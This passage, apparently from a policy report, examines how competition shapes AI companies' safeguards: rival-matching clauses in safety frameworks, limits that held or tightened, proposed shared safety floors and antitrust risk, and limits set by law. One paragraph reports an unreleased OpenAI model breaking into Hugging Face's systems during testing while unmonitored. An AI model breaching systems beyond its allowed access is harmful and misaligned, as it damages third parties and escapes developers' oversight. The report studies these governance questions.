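| Anthropic | May 2025 | Lowering safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Adjusting security levels for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security |
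| Meta | February 2025 | Treating a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| Microsoft, Amazon | February 2025 | Judging a model by how much it adds to what other tools already offer |

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if a rival releases such a model, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) shortens the clause to "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line.

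Some of these provisions have changed quickly. Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments, but the company broadened the exception in October 2024. Google DeepMind, by contrast, wrote in February 2025 that adopting its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", then deleted that line seven months later.

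OpenAI's clause was still in force in September 2026, although the company had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework containing it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to the company's newest model and linked to the April 2025 announcement. By the end of that month, OpenAI was working on another framework, for safety cases, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

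In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that dropped an earlier promise to stop training a model if the necessary safeguards were not ready. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors kept going. The promise concerned training more than deployment, but Kaplan's explanation is unusually direct evidence that a company weakened a safety commitment because of its rivals.

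A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if a rival's unprotected model gives nearly every attacker a substitute, keeping a filter may do more harm than good, because the filter still blocks legitimate users.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can tell when they are in that situation. A company would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not add to the total risk. Developers struggle to assess even their own models, and they keep some safeguards confidential.

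The argument is also stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents. An attacker needs only one unprotected model, so a second may add little, but accidents increase with the number of users. If a rival with 1 million users drops a safeguard and this harms one user in 100,000, 10 people are harmed. If a company with 100 million users follows, another 1,000 are harmed at the same rate. Even for misuse, two unprotected models can be more dangerous than one if an attacker combines their different strengths.

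OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival in principle prevents the two companies from repeatedly weakening their safeguards to match each other, because they cannot both be the stricter one. But the promise makes the least careful developer a reference point for all the others. And if each company underestimates the other's safeguards, both can weaken their own while each believes it is still stricter.

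### Limits that held or tightened

Some companies have added safety measures in the middle of intense competition, even when those measures slowed them down or required more computing. In 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then made detailed monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing. It also paused training for about two weeks. Monitoring is not a capability restriction, but the episode shows that a company can devote more resources to safety under competition, at least after a public failure.

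The Chinese developer Moonshot AI removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one is far better at hacking even without that material.

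Moonshot changed the model itself, so its measure is useful here only as a comparison. The company published the weights in November, so users could easily have avoided a filter at deployment. Removing the material from training at least makes the ability harder to recover. The removal does not seem to have ruined the model's competitive position. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that in early December the model led other open-weight models on a general index, but such an index could easily miss a loss that matters to security professionals.

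Regulators played a larger part in the case of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026 people on the social network X were using Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Authorities in several countries opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. xAI first limited Grok's image functions on X to paying subscribers. Within a week it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

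Limiting the dangerous function to subscribers made users easier to identify, but anyone who paid could still use it. The later ban was closer to a true safety limit because paying did not lift it. It also restricted legitimate users little compared with a filter on biology or cybersecurity, since few people have a good reason to undress a stranger in a photograph. This makes the case among the easiest for a regulator that wants to reverse a company's decision.

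These histories cannot show how much competition mattered, because nobody can observe what Microsoft would have done without Google, or xAI without the investigations. Companies also choose which reasons to publish, and responding to users sounds better than matching rivals. It is similarly unclear how much competition contributed to the loosening of Claude Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, because Anthropic had retrained the classifier and also had a commercial reason to win back biologists.

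The known cases are also a biased sample, because journalists report dramatic limits and reversals, while a deployer can change a classifier's threshold without leaving a public trace. A better study would record every change that many deployers made to their limits, along with the dates of repairs, complaints and rivals' launches. If limits loosened more often just after a rival's launch, even when no repair had been made, that would be evidence of competitive pressure.

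### Agreed floors and antitrust law

Companies that want to keep a limit but fear losing customers could all agree to keep it. In 2026 many of them called for something similar, though mostly for the pace of AI development rather than for limits on finished products. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort. OpenAI made its own appeal in September, as reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026).

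On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each agreed threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, and says that its own pause in training hurt its competitive position. The proposal does not yet specify the thresholds or how developers would pass the safety check.

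This argument uses the same reasoning as the payoff table, and it comes from one of the firms in the table. The firm has an interest in the argument, though that does not make it false. A company near the front loses less from a limit that applies to everyone than from one it adopts alone, and small competitors find it harder to follow rules that require expensive monitoring. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made a similar proposal for legislation, and Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture".

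Competition law can also make it harder for companies to agree on shared limits. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that AI companies coordinate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Joint research leaves each company free to offer the best product it can. An agreement that all chatbots will refuse the same questions, or slow down after the same number of requests, is legally riskier because the companies would be agreeing to give customers less.

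In September 2026, subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Executives who express similar opinions have not necessarily agreed on anything, but the suit may make companies more cautious about discussing limits with each other even if it fails. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

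Such guidance could use a distinction from Askell and colleagues, who point out that firms can agree on a minimum level of safety and still compete on everything else. Nuclear power companies do this by inspecting one another's plants through a common industry body. That body also works with a government regulator, which may explain why it has been more successful than a voluntary programme in the American chemical industry. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also favours combining joint action by developers with government measures that change their incentives.

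### Limits required by law

A law can prevent every firm it covers from dropping a limit, or make doing so expensive, without any agreement between competitors. Most legislation on advanced AI does not yet work this way. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework but lets them choose most of the safeguards. OpenAI has written a separate governance document to meet that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Williams and colleagues found it unclear whether the EU rules let a company weaken protections against misuse or accidents because a competitor has weaker ones.

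Laws that require particular limits tend to concern children and companion chatbots. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion services to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. The services must also take measures against showing minors sexually explicit images and have a procedure for conversations about suicide. People harmed by a violation can sue. No service operating in California can therefore lawfully win customers by dropping these protections.

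The reminder is a mild measure, since the user can dismiss it. It is also easy to verify (unlike the accuracy of a biology classifier), which makes it more politically feasible in Shlegeris's sense.

A national law also covers only part of the market. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can move to countries with looser rules, and governments may then compete to attract them. A limit that protects a deployer's own customers can still work, because a 15-year-old using a large commercial app in California gets the reminder whatever other countries do. But a limit meant to stop a determined attacker achieves much less if the attacker can use a foreign model.

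Fixed numbers in laws can also become outdated. Microsoft's five-turn cap may have been a reasonable response to an erratic chatbot in February 2023, but by June the company allowed 30 turns. If a legislature had made the five-turn cap law, it would have kept restricting users after Microsoft had fixed the fault. A fixed token quota becomes too loose instead, because newer models can do more dangerous work within it each year. A law could require deployers to meet a stated level of protection and let them choose the limit, but regulators would then need a reliable way to measure that protection.
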